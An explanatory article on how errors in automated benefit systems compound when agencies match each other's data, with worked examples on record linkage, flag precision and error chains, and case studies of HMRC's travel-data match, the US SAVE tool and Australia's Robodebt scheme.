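# How errors compound when automated benefit systems share data between government agencies

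## What happens when one agency uses another agency's data to decide who qualifies?

Most government benefits have conditions, such as an income below a set limit, a child in the household or a home in the country. An eligibility system is the software and rules an agency uses to decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit and how much is due. It can rely on claimants' forms, but many agencies also check the forms against records that another body collected for its own purposes, such as tax returns, payrolls, bank balances, address registers or airline passenger lists. Data matching means comparing one agency's records on people with another's to find discrepancies. The source agency is the body that collected the data, and the receiving agency is the one that acts on it.

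Matching takes two main forms. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022), a guide for US legislators, describes "classic" matching as comparing whole files at once, such as every federal employee with every recipient of a benefit. "Front-end verification" means checking a single applicant against another agency's file before the benefit starts. A mistake in a classic match can stop a benefit that a household already relies on, while a mistake in front-end verification can keep an eligible applicant from receiving it.

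Agencies match data chiefly to save money. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and it estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) attributes most of this to claimants who had not reported a change, such as a move abroad or a teenager leaving full-time education. Claimants have no formal duty to reconfirm anything until the child turns 16, so a wrong payment can run for years. HMRC could have asked every family to confirm its details regularly, but it judged that questioning a smaller group, identified by data matching, would burden people less overall.

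*Computer Matching* (1993), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, lists recovering money already paid out as another aim of matching, alongside checking eligibility. The auditors found that agencies had justified matching with billions of dollars in projected savings but often lacked the data to support those figures. Matching can also spare people a good deal of paperwork, a benefit unrelated to fraud. The Netherlands keeps ten basic registers of people, homes, vehicles, businesses and other subjects, which government bodies share so that citizens have to supply each fact only once.

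US agencies began computer matching in the early 1970s, when a few states checked welfare recipients against wage records. The federal government followed in 1977 with Project Match, which compared welfare rolls with the federal payroll. *Project Match* (Jacobson, 1977), a Civil Service Commission memo to personnel directors, described its targets as employees "illegally receiving" welfare before the nationwide review had found any. According to the magazine Time, computers compared 1.8 million federal workers with the welfare lists of 21 states and found 26,334 names on both. *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1986), a study for Congress, recounts that by March 1978 officials had a list of 7,100 possibly ineligible employees and more information than they could follow up. In testimony, CLASP (2022), an American anti-poverty organisation,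 described how states had to post magnetic tapes to another agency and wait for results by mail, which were often inaccurate or too late to use. Congress nevertheless required states to match wages for the main cash welfare programme in 1979, and in 1984 it made them set up verification systems covering several programmes at once. The number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984, and in 1988 Congress passed a law setting procedures for them.

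### One claimant, five steps

Ruth Kearney, an invented claimant, lives in Belfast with her two children, works for a local firm and receives Child Benefit. One summer she flies with the children from Belfast to Spain, then returns on a cheaper flight to Dublin and takes the bus north across the land border. In August 2025, HMRC began matching its Child Benefit claims on a large scale against travel data from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The National Audit Office found that this match flagged people who had made similar journeys.

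The process begins when the Home Office receives data from the airlines. Its file on Ruth contains a flight out of the United Kingdom and no flight back. The file is accurate about her flights from British airports, but it is a poor guide to where she lives, and nobody collected it for that purpose. HMRC also knew that the data record an intention to travel, so a passenger who cancels a trip can look like one who left.

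The next step in data matching is linkage, which determines which records belong to the same person. If both agencies hold the same number for each person, a computer can join the files on that number, though people forget their numbers and clerks mistype them. Otherwise, it has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which identify a person only in combination. Christen and Schnell (2021), in *Big Data is not the New Oil*, draw on decades of work with population databases to list the difficulties. A woman who marries may change both her surname and her address, leaving one person with two records. Twins may differ only in their first names, and a computer may take them for one person. "Gail", "Gayle" and "Gale" are all correct spellings.

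A false match joins the records of two different people, and a missed match fails to join two records of the same person. Either can hurt a claimant. If Ruth had flown straight back to Belfast on a ticket in her maiden name, a missed match could have left the same gap in her travel history. In fact, the system correctly linked her two records.

The computer then compares the linked records. HMRC's record contains a British address and a live claim, while the Home Office's contains an apparent absence of more than 12 weeks. This discrepancy could mean that the claimant emigrated, or that they came home by a route the Home Office didn't record, such as a bus from Dublin.

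A rule then turns the discrepancy into a flag, which marks a case as suspect before anyone has confirmed that something is wrong. HMRC treated an absence of more than 12 weeks as grounds for a possible investigation. During a pilot in 2024, experienced staff checked the payroll tax system for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted the family. This check would have cleared Ruth because of her wages. For the larger rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It thought the check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, so Ruth remains flagged.

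A flag's usefulness depends on its precision, the share of flagged people who really are ineligible. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated in the first rollout as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. Another 59% of the rollout matches turned out to be eligible or dropped out on the payroll check. HMRC said the rate fell because it had started to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. If that is right, some of the people it cleared may have been ineligible, and part of the drop reflects a less strict check rather than worse flags. Measured precision always depends on how thoroughly and strictly investigators check the flags.

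Early data matches also had low confirmation rates. Time reported that in a trial run of Project Match on 6,000 Washington employees of the welfare department, 77 of the 216 hits (36%) were people who proved wholly ineligible, and another 39 were receiving too much. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked federal agencies what share of their hits had been confirmed, the answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and for most matches the agencies had no figure.

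In the last step, HMRC, the receiving agency, suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and sent a letter asking for evidence of residence. For people who had travelled to Spain or elsewhere in the European Economic Area, the letter ran to 14 pages and contained more than 70 standard questions. The suspension is an adverse decision, meaning one that stops, cuts or reclaims a payment, or penalises a person. It also puts the burden of proof on claimants, who lose if they cannot supply the evidence. Ruth has to show that she came back to the country, without HMRC having to show that she left, and her evidence may be a bus ticket she threw away.

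Redress means reversing the wrong decision, correcting the record and compensating for the loss. If she manages it, HMRC can restart her payments and send her the missing months, but the Home Office holds the incomplete travel history, and a later match can flag her again unless somebody corrects it there. Widlak and Peeters (2020), in *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence*, distinguish the work of getting an error corrected from the harm the error does in the meantime, such as a lost benefit. They argue that citizens bear both, and that sharing data among many organisations makes both worse. Their example is a Dutch woman whose troubles began when the police made an error registering her stolen car.

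### Three ways errors compound

Ruth's case is small, but errors like the one in her case become a larger problem when they compound. They can multiply along the steps of a decision, spread to other agencies, or grow over time. Each of these processes happens in a different place and would need a different fix.

Errors compound within a single decision because each step takes the previous step's output as given. In 1982, Massachusetts matched its welfare recipients against bank records and sent termination notices to about 160 people. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, more than 110 of them had come under suspicion because of erroneous information. Some had a wrong Social Security number on file, so the match linked them to the wrong bank records. Others were linked to their own accounts, but the comparison counted money held in trust for a burial, which should have been excluded.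 Even a careful eligibility rule can't correct a wrong link unless someone reviews the case.

When an agency uses another agency's data to decide who qualifies, it can act on that agency's wrong records or wrong conclusions. DutchNews.nl's *Minor government errors have a major impact on the man in the street* (2014) reported on a study by the national audit office, which found that a mistake in one Dutch address can pass to the tax office, the student loan service and the water boards. The study also described a family from Woerden whom the authorities had wrongly registered as emigrated. The family lost various benefits and fell into serious financial difficulty. Because the agencies took their data from shared registers instead of asking people to fill in forms, the family never had a chance to give the tax office or anyone else the right answer. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Citizens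 and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019) found that people still had great difficulty tracing where such an error had begun, and could hardly ever undo the consequences without help from an authority that understood the registers.

Errors grow over time when nobody notices them or when each month adds to the sum. HMRC's pilot used 12 months of travel data, but its 2025 rollout used five years, so a return journey missing since 2021 could look like four years of overpaid benefit. Older errors are also harder for claimants to disprove, because payslips get lost, employers close, and the official record is often the only one anybody kept.

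The three can make one another worse. Once a wrong flag has spread to two other agencies, it will usually stay in their records after the first agency corrects it, and the longer it stays, the more likely it is to be used in a new match.

### Fixed rules, for the most part

Very little of this requires artificial intelligence. Most of the systems behind the best-known failures applied fixed rules that people had written in advance, such as opening a case if two figures differ, or deciding without a reply if none arrives. A clerk with enough time could have applied the same rules, but software could apply a bad one to several hundred thousand people before the complaints reached anyone able to change it. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools and databases to carry out a task in several steps with little direction, could do some of the same work, but none of these failures required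 one.

The largest of these cases was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from early 2015 to late 2019. The welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax office data. Where the two differed without explanation, Services Australia acknowledges, it calculated some debts by income averaging. This method spreads income for a long period evenly over shorter ones, regardless of when the person earned it. Bouwmeester reports in *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) that about 470,000 people faced wrongful debt collection as a result, and describes the method of flagging them as "a simple algorithm". In Michigan, an automated system called MiDAS, built to police unemployment benefits, produced some 34,000 false accusations of fraud. The Dutch Tax Authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients of childcare benefits as deliberate frauds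 between 2012 and 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Of these fixed-rule systems, the Dutch one comes closest to being an exception, because the authority used a risk-detection algorithm to help choose whom to pursue. In China, courts and government departments blacklist people and companies, for instance for ignoring a court judgment, and other bodies then restrict what they may do.

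## Where do errors enter when databases are joined, and how do they multiply?

Some records are wrong before anyone shares them. Others are good enough for the agency that collected them and cause errors only when another agency compares them with its own records. The errors come in five kinds, and a remedy for one kind often does not fix another.

### Five kinds of error

The simplest error is attaching one person's record to someone else. SAVE, a US government service that tells other agencies whether a person is a citizen, accepts searches by name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, so in a file of 300 million people about 30,000 share any given ending, and the search has to rely on name and birth date to tell them apart. Kathleen Romig, a former Social Security official, gave the newsroom ProPublica the example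 of two Jane Smiths, one a citizen and the other not. A search on a partial number could return the noncitizen's status for the citizen.

A record can also be missing, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show why. Christen and Schnell recount that in October 2020, health officials in England missed 15,841 positive Covid tests because they had stored daily cases in an old spreadsheet format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Nothing in the file showed that it was incomplete. The Home Office's data had the same kind of gap, with no record of Ruth Kearney's bus journey home from Dublin.

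Other records were correct when entered but are now out of date. In the German social security database, staff enter a person's education when they open the record and do not regularly update it, so a surgeon who had a paid job while at school may still be listed with a pupil's education. In 2019 the Texas Secretary of State's office, which oversees elections, announced that it had identified 95,000 registered voters as potential noncitizens. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that many were immigrants who had since become citizens, and the state settled the lawsuit that followed.

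Two agencies may also use the same word for different things. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs SAVE, reported about 2,500 "noncitizen voters" in Georgia. Groves (2026), in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*, found that most had applied to register but were still "pending", which in Georgia means they were not on the rolls. A similar mistake occurred in the Massachusetts bank match, which counted money set aside for a burial as ordinary savings.

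Finally, two correct records may cover different periods. A tax return covers a year, while a benefit may depend on income in a single fortnight. A student who worked all summer and claimed in the winter can report truthfully to both offices and still have figures that disagree. Robodebt's income averaging turned this kind of mismatch into debts. Delays can also cause mismatches. Many organisations learn of a death or a move months late, or never, so a match may compare one agency's current file with another's old one.

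Only the Jane Smith error is a linkage failure. Better linkage software would not prevent the others, because an outdated record, an ambiguous word or records that cover different periods can produce a false discrepancy even when the computer joins the right two records.

### How software scores a pair of records

When both files identify each person by the same number, manually written matching rules can allow for small errors in it. *Confidentiality and linked data* (Ritchie and Smith, 2018), a review for Britain's official statisticians, describes how the US National Cancer Institute links records in two passes. The first requires the same Social Security number and some other matching details, such as first and last name. The second accepts seven or eight matching digits if the name, birth month and sex are identical, so one mistyped digit need not prevent a correct match.

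Without a dependable number, agencies and researchers often turn to probabilistic linkage. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, published the standard model in 1969, and Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, set it out in modern notation. The program compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. One, written m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 100% because people move, marry and make typing mistakes. The other, written u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, the pair receives this agreement weight:

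weight = log(m ÷ u)

If the field differs, the weight is log((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u)), which is normally negative. The program adds the weights to get a score for the pair. The probabilities below are invented. The logarithms are in base 10, so each extra point makes the evidence for a match ten times as strong.

| Field | Agrees for the same person (m) | Agrees for different people (u) | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
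|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 95% | 1% | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Surname | 95% | 0.1% | +3.0 | −1.3 |
| Date of birth | 98% | 0.004% | +4.4 | −1.7 |
| Postal district | 80% | 0.1% | +2.9 | −0.7 |

Two records that agree on everything score 12.3. If a woman marries, changes her surname and moves, her old and new records agree only on first name and date of birth, and they score 4.4. The records of twin sisters who live with their parents differ only in first name, and they score 9.0. Under this scoring, the twins' records are a much stronger match than the married woman's two records, even though the twins are different people.

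The program then usually links every pair above an upper threshold, rejects every pair below a lower one, and refers those in between to a person. Lower thresholds mean fewer missed matches but more false ones. Kamat and Gutman describe the choice of thresholds as subjective, with analysts reviewing pairs by hand or comparing the quality of the links at different settings. In the example, any threshold low enough to link the married woman's records also joins the twins, so no single threshold treats both cases correctly. An agency can have staff review such pairs, if it has enough staff, or collect another field, such as surname at birth.

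The twins score so high because the basic model assumes that the fields are independent. It counts their shared surname, birth date and address as three separate coincidences, although all three follow from their being twins. Statisticians have developed versions that allow for such dependence, but the basic one is still widely used.

The right threshold also depends on the size of the files. Suppose two files each cover the same million people. They contain a trillion possible pairs, of which only a million are true, so before any comparison the odds against a given pair are about a million to one. A score of 6 brings those odds to even. The married woman's score of 4.4 gives about a 1 in 40 chance that both records are hers, though in files of 10,000 people the same score would make it about 70%. Ritchie and Smith report that software trained on known links scored around 0.95 out of 1 on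 three of four test sets, using a measure that penalises both kinds of linkage error. Christen and Schnell warn against expecting the same from national databases, where many more people share a name or a town.

Two large databases can produce a trillion possible pairs of records, so programs usually compare only records that already agree on some field, a shortcut known as blocking. If that field is the surname, the program never compares the records of a woman listed under her maiden name in one database and her married name in the other, however well it scores the pairs it does compare.

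Which matching error an agency should guard against depends on whether it treats a link between records or the lack of one as suspicious. When a welfare office searches bank files for undeclared savings, a false match harms the claimant, while a missed match costs the state money. When an office looks for proof that someone returned to the country or is a citizen, a missed match harms an innocent person. A strict matching threshold therefore protects claimants in the bank search but puts them at risk in the search for proof.

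### Who gets the bad links

Linkage errors affect some groups more than others, which Christen and Schnell trace to differences in personal details. Some migrants' names do not fit the first, middle and last name boxes of a Western form, and clerks may put the family name where the given name belongs. Names written in another alphabet can have several correct spellings in the Roman alphabet. Women change surnames on marriage more often than men, and young people change address more often than old people. All of this lowers m, the chance that two records of the same person agree, and so raises the number of missed matches.

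The opposite error can also fall mainly on particular groups. When a person's day and month of birth are unknown, data entry staff often type 1 January. In the example above, an agreed birth date earned 4.4 points because two strangers share one only about once in 25,000 pairs. Two strangers who both have the default date share it about once in 70, if their birth years are spread over 70 years, so the agreement should earn about 1.8 points. The program still awards 4.4, which overstates the evidence from the birth date several hundredfold. If the two also share a surname that is rare nationally but common in their community, the program overstates the evidence from the surname as well. Ritchie and Smith note that the frequency of family names varies from place to place and over time, so accurate linkage depends on estimating it correctly.

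The evidence that this pattern exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Christen and Schnell draw on decades of work with such data to explain how the bias arises, but they do not measure it for each group. Kamat and Gutman also warn that some groups of records are less likely to link, which concerns them because those people then drop out of research. In a benefit system, they may not get their benefits. To measure the gap in its own match, an agency would have to check a sample of links by hand for each group, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small community is very high.

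### How many of the flags are right

Even a match with low error rates can flag more eligible people than ineligible ones, because there are usually many more eligible people to be wrong about. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on three quantities:

precision = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of claimants who are ineligible, c is the share of ineligible claimants the match catches, and f is the share of eligible claimants it wrongly flags. Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 claimants are ineligible, and the match catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 ineligible claimants and 19,600 of the 980,000 eligible ones. Precision is 18,000 out of 37,600, or 48%, so if an agency stopped every flagged payment, slightly more than half of the people affected would be eligible.

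A larger share of flags are wrong when fewer claimants are ineligible. If only 0.1% of claimants were ineligible, the same match would produce 900 correct flags and 19,980 wrong ones, a precision of 4%.

A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose an investigator looks at another source, such as payroll data, and this clears 80% of the wrong flags but also mistakenly clears 5% of the right ones. That leaves 17,100 right flags and 3,920 wrong ones, so precision rises to 81%, but 900 ineligible people whom the match had correctly flagged are missed. The gain depends on the check being independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the match. An investigator who opens the same faulty record that produced the flag will see the same wrong information.

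| What the agency does after the match | Right flags left | Wrong flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| Independent second check | 17,100 | 3,920 | 81% |
| Second check that shares the source of half the wrong flags | 17,100 | 11,760 | 59% |
| Second check of the same faulty source | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |

Checking the same source again may also do some harm, because the file then shows two confirmations based on one piece of evidence. Ritchie and Smith describe the same condition in machine learning, where several mediocre classifiers can reach an accurate answer by voting if they make different types of errors.

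### Chains of steps

Precision concerns one match, but a decision usually needs several steps to go right. Suppose there are five, as in Ruth's case, each right 98% of the time, and that an error at one says nothing about the chance of an error at another. All five go right in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 of cases, or about 90%, so about 10% of cases contain at least one error. For n steps that are each right with probability q, the formula is:

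share of cases with an error = 1 − qⁿ

If ten steps each handle 98% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, about 18% of cases would end up with at least one error. A manager who audits each step separately will find 98% accuracy and may never see the combined error rate.

In practice errors tend to cluster, partly because the same record often feeds several steps. One agency may have copied its data from another, so two files that seem to corroborate each other have a single origin, as with the shared Dutch address registers. People whose names are hard to spell are also more likely than others to have trouble at each agency they deal with.

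When errors cluster on the same people, fewer cases are affected across a chain of steps. If the same 2% of people have errors at all five steps, only 2% of cases contain an error, so the 10% figure is close to the worst case for five steps that are each 98% accurate. But correcting one error does not resolve those people's cases, because the next step fails too. Clustering also makes a second check less useful, because the check is most likely to miss the cases that most need catching. It achieves 81% precision only if it draws on separate evidence. An agency that assumes errors are independent will tend to overestimate how many people they affect and underestimate how hard it is for those people to get them fixed.

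### SAVE: a benefits tool turned on voters

Congress ordered the creation of SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain benefits. States must still use it for programmes such as food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), SAVE for nearly four decades mainly searched the immigration files of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one person at a time, using an immigration number. In 2025 DHS connected it to Social Security records and let agencies upload whole lists. SAVE could now return answers about people born in the United States, on whom DHS normally has no file, and states began to run their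 voter rolls through it. These voter checks have produced far more public evidence of SAVE's errors than its benefit checks have, though both rely on the same records.

A state uploads each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number. The Social Security Administration compares these with its own file and reports to DHS whether each item matches and whether the file lists the person as a citizen. If this check does not confirm citizenship and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems, and an analyst then reviews any unresolved cases. If citizenship is still unconfirmed, SAVE prompts the state to ask the person for proof.

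The weak point is the citizenship entry in the Social Security file. When an immigrant obtains a number before becoming a citizen, the Social Security Administration records them as a noncitizen. Nobody has to report a later naturalisation, because it would not necessarily affect benefits. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation that sued over the expansion, says the data are also incomplete for citizens born before 1981. One of its members in Virginia tried and failed to correct an outdated entry before the November 2025 elections. The agency cautioned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but "may not be current" if used later for other purposes.

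SAVE flags few voters as potential noncitizens. In April 2026 a spokesman for the immigration agency that runs SAVE within DHS said that states had run more than 60 million voters through it and that it had flagged 21,000, or about 1 in 2,900, NPR (2026) reported. Texas had 2,724 flags among 18 million voters. The voters SAVE cannot classify are a larger group but get less attention. In results from late August 2025, which the American Civil Liberties Union obtained and ProPublica reported, SAVE identified 96.3% of voters as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens, but for 3.1% it either found no record or needed more information. States had checked some 33 million voters by about that time, so 3.1% is around a million people. If SAVE still could not verify a voter, the states' agreements required officials to ask for proof of citizenship.

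The best overall figure for how many flagged people were citizens is 22%, from an examination of the tool reported in News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). Local results vary widely. The Texas Tribune reported that more than half of the flagged voters in Boone County, Missouri, proved to be citizens, including one whom the county's own staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. Other flags were correct. PolitiFact reported that Polk County, Florida, had confirmed 69 flagged people as noncitizens and removed them, and that Alachua County had removed nine, three of whom had voted within the past four years. Polk County could not say how many people the tool had flagged in total, so we cannot calculate what share of its flags there were correct.

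If the 22% held for all 21,000 flags, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 4,600 citizens, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the voters it checked. Few government databases have a lower error rate. Yet more than one in five of the people flagged would be citizens, because noncitizens on voter rolls are so rare that even a tiny error rate among citizens produces a large share of the flags.

DHS's published accuracy rate covers only manual reviews, and gives the share in which staff verified the record correctly. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the department had cut its target from 99% to 97%, and that the measured rate had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. The agency told Congress that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees in the 2025 buyouts. The rate differs from precision, which is the share of people labelled noncitizens who are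 in fact noncitizens. Suppose that analysts review 10,000 cases, that 300 of the people are noncitizens, and that the analysts are right about 98% of each group. They would correctly identify 294 noncitizens and wrongly label 194 citizens, so 40% of the people they labelled noncitizens would be citizens.

For many naturalised citizens, the 16 further systems and the analysts are probably a strong second check like the one in the earlier example, because DHS keeps its own naturalisation records. They help less with the most common wrong flags, which the agency says involve people born abroad who were citizens at birth but never obtained an official record of it, and children who became citizens automatically through a parent and never updated their files. Searching 16 more federal systems will not correct these flags if none of them has a record of the person's citizenship.

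Votebeat (2026), a news organisation that covers elections, reported in May that Texas was checking a separate source, the department that issues driving licences, to see whether its 2,724 flagged voters had already shown proof of citizenship there. The Texas Tribune reported that some had. The state's elections director said that counties should reinstate any of these voters they had removed. By then, citizens had been receiving demands for proof of citizenship for months. One, interviewed in NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), had been voting for almost ten years.

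Defenders of SAVE first point out that several states had sued over the old tool because it could not answer most of their questions. The states often did not know a voter's immigration number, and citizens from birth do not have one. States also have a legal duty to keep their rolls accurate, and 27 of them use SAVE to check voters' citizenship. The Department of Justice stresses in its *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) that SAVE "does not disqualify any voter" and never declares anyone a noncitizen. It only tells a state whether the federal government can confirm citizenship, and the state decides what to do. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which supports the tool, told The Washington Times that 98% was good for a government programme.

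SAVE reports only what it can confirm, but officials act on its results. DHS instructs officials to ask for proof when SAVE cannot confirm someone, and Texas cancelled some citizens' voter registrations after federal records had misclassified them. The D.C. Circuit concluded that states will react predictably to an adverse result, since they use the tool because they expect it to inform their decisions. The same holds for a benefits office that receives a "not confirmed" result about an applicant.

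The court cases so far have mostly been about whether the agencies may share the data at all. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the expanded tool in June in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), and the D.C. Circuit refused in September to suspend that ruling. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting, so the government may use the expanded tool while the appeal continues.

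## How did Australia turn tax records into false welfare debts?

Most of Robodebt's false debts arose because the welfare agency Centrelink assesses income by the fortnight and the tax office assesses it by the year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), later Services Australia, ran Centrelink and matched its records with the tax office's. The matching seldom linked the wrong people, producing only about 20 mismatched identities a year according to Glenn (2017), *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

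### From the tax record to the debt collector

DHS had run this match since 2004. Each year it sent the tax office a file with the names, birth dates and past addresses of everyone who had received income support. The tax office looked these people up and sent back what their employers had reported paying them. DHS used only the matches the tax office rated in its top three grades of confidence. It then compared each person's income for the year with the total they had declared to Centrelink, and found about 300,000 likely overpayments a year.

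DHS had the resources to investigate only the 20,000 or so cases it considered riskiest. A compliance officer asked each person for payslips and, if these did not resolve the case, required the employer to provide payroll records for each fortnight. The officer could spread a person's annual income evenly over the year only after trying every other source. DHS's own guidelines warned that this averaging gave a wrong result for people who had worked for only part of the year.

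In February 2015 DHS proposed to review every discrepancy it had stored since the 2010-11 tax year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, reported that the government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these reviews. DHS planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone.

Under the new process, DHS wrote to people and told them to "confirm" online the income their employer had reported. If they did not reply by the deadline, or if they agreed with the annual total, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported, then applied the income test to each fortnight on benefit. Wherever this averaged income meant a lower benefit than Centrelink had paid, the difference became a debt, often with a 10% penalty. DHS passed unpaid debts to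 collection agencies and could also deduct money from a current benefit or take a tax refund.

People who confirmed a correct income figure could therefore be given a false debt. One complainant, whom Glenn calls Mr S, was a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he was out of work. He confirmed the tax office's figure because it was right for the year, and received a debt of A$3,777. When he challenged the debt and supplied more detail, DHS reduced it to zero.

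### How averaging creates income that nobody earned

Suppose a single warehouse worker earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the 2011-12 tax year, then lost the job and spent the other 13 fortnights on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time. The worker truthfully reported no income while on the benefit. The tax office's total of A$26,000 is also correct, but the employer listed the whole tax year as the period of employment.

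Newstart paid a single person about A$490 a fortnight at the time. The first A$62 of income in a fortnight had no effect. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. An averaged income of A$1,000 therefore gives:

reduction = 0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = A$544

That is more than the whole benefit, so on the averaged figures the worker was entitled to nothing.

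| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Income really earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit Centrelink paid | none claimed | A$490 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$0 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$490 |

The debt comes to 13 × A$490 = A$6,370, or A$7,007 with the penalty. Averaging has moved A$13,000 from the months when the worker claimed nothing to the months on benefit, where it looks like undeclared income. If the employer had reported the true dates, the software would have left the whole A$26,000 in the first half of the year and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Even true start and end dates could mislead. In Glenn's example, a student works two weeks in each holiday, and the employer may report this as one unbroken job.

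Averaging sometimes helped claimants. Someone on Newstart all year who earned A$120 every second fortnight should have lost A$29 of benefit each time, but their average income of A$60 was below the free allowance and did not reduce the benefit at all. These gains were small, but the losses could be large because of how averaging treated high earnings. The benefit fell to zero at an income of about A$910 a fortnight, so earnings above that should have had no further effect. Averaging moved them into fortnights with lower income, where they could reduce the benefit.

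Averaging is accurate only when earnings are steady, and few benefit recipients with earnings had a steady income. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and described the results on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy website. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over a tax year for less than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on Newstart and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. People also moved on and off benefits during the year. In 2015-16, about 500,000 joined Newstart and 325,000 left it.

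### What changed, and at what scale

Data matching and income averaging both predated 2015. DHS told Glenn that since the early 1980s it had averaged incomes when it lacked detailed information. The Royal Commission listed five differences between Robodebt and the earlier practice.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office figure | A reason to investigate | Enough to raise a debt, even if neither employer nor recipient had confirmed it |
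| Gathering evidence | Officers examined the file and could compel employers to answer | Recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and a possible penalty |
| Averaging | Used in limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless DHS had accepted other information |
| Staff | A compliance officer on each case | As few as possible, with most cases handled online |
| Years covered | One year at a time | Several past years together, going back about five |

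The first four differences removed the independent second check. An employer's payroll records could show that a discrepancy was innocent, because they contained the fortnightly detail that the tax record lacked. A recipient who confirmed the annual total online was only repeating the tax record. Because of the fifth difference, many people had to find payslips from years earlier, although DHS had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

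When staff tested the approach in 2015, only about 40% of the people they wrote to made contact. DHS still expanded it in September 2016, from a trial of about 1,000 cases to 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as it used to investigate in a year. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards the website. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people in the online programme (99,404) had debts based on averaged income.

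After heavy press criticism in December 2016 and January 2017, DHS added the telephone number, sent the first letters by registered post and began accepting bank statements as evidence, but it did not stop averaging. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the online programme before 2017 and 928,751 in the two versions that followed. About four in five of these reviews therefore came after newspapers had reported demonstrably wrong debts. A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* (2022) that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, somewhat below Bouwmeester's figure of 470,000, perhaps because some people had more than one debt.

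### The dispute over the 20%

In about 20% of cases, people who received a letter explained the discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing. Glenn rejected critics' description of this as an error rate, because DHS had only asked these people for an explanation, which is reasonable after a data match. The old manual process had cleared a similar share, from 17% in 2007-08 to 25.5% in 2009-10.

Glenn was right that a wrong flag is not yet a false debt. But for the same reason, the 20% is no evidence that the remaining debts were correct. Suppose DHS writes to 100 people, 60 never answer, and 20 of the 40 who do answer show that they owe nothing. DHS would record debts for the other 80, even though half of the people who answered were wrongly flagged and nobody has checked the 60 who never answered. The example is invented, but 60% of people in the 2015 pilot did not make contact.

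The figure also treated a debt as confirmed whatever its size. Glenn describes five complainants whose debts DHS reassessed:

| Complainant | First debt | After reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

The five complainants' combined debts fell by 93%. Three of them still owed something, so counting only the people who turned out to owe nothing would have missed the errors in their cases. These cases cannot show how common such errors were, because people who complain to an ombudsman are not a typical sample. DHS told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low, so it could not show this either.

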